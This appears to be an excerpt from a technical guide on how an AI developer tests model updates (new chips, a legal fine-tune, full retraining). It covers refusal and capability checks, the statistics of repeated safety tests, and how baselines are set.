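| | New chips, same weights | Fine-tune on legal questions | Retraining from scratch |
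|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional class | Minor | Intermediate | New qualification |
| First check | Token probabilities against a trusted copy | Gain on new legal questions | Full capability tests, with tools and extra training to draw out abilities |
| Safety tests | Short paired test of refusals and quality | Paired tests of refusals, unrelated subjects and prompts like the training data | All safety evaluations, with new attacks |
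| Higher-level tests | Long sessions and heavy traffic through the live routing system | Long legal tasks with the tools customers use | Long tasks in many fields, then a shadow or canary deployment |
| Outside check | Occasional audit of records | Sealed prompts for a sample of updates | Independent evaluation before release |

The move to new chips best suits a small test program, because the developer intends no change in behavior. Small differences in the arithmetic are normal, so the developer compares the token probabilities with those from serving setups it has already approved. It also checks any fast approximation directly against an exact calculation, across many input lengths and numbers of simultaneous requests. If the probabilities differ by more than usual, the developer runs the broader tests in the middle column. If the developer also lowers numerical precision, it starts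 with those broader tests, because rounding can change whether the model refuses a particular request.

The legal fine-tune needs to improve performance on legal questions without unacceptable losses elsewhere. The developer tests refusals with the filters on and off, compares the model with both the original baseline and the latest version, and looks for growth in internal features linked to misbehavior. If the developer plans to repeat the fine-tune every month, it should start by training several copies with different seeds to learn how much the results vary.

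A harmless update with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent safety tests will pass all ten only about 60% of the time. A composites-style retest would help, but an update whose loss is exactly at the margin would then have about a 10% chance of passing at least one of two attempts, instead of 5% with a single attempt. The developer can keep this risk at or below 5% by allowing 2.5% for each attempt, and should use new prompts for the second.

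Retraining replaces every weight, so the old model's results cannot replace tests of the new one, even if the recipe is the same. The developer can still reuse its test methods, graders and serving checks, which would save some of the work of a first qualification. If the developer has done only one training run, it doesn't know how much another would have differed, so it should leave a wider margin below any dangerous threshold. If the new model passes, it becomes the next baseline, but the developer should first compare it with the old baseline. Otherwise each retraining would restart the count toward the limit on accumulated loss.
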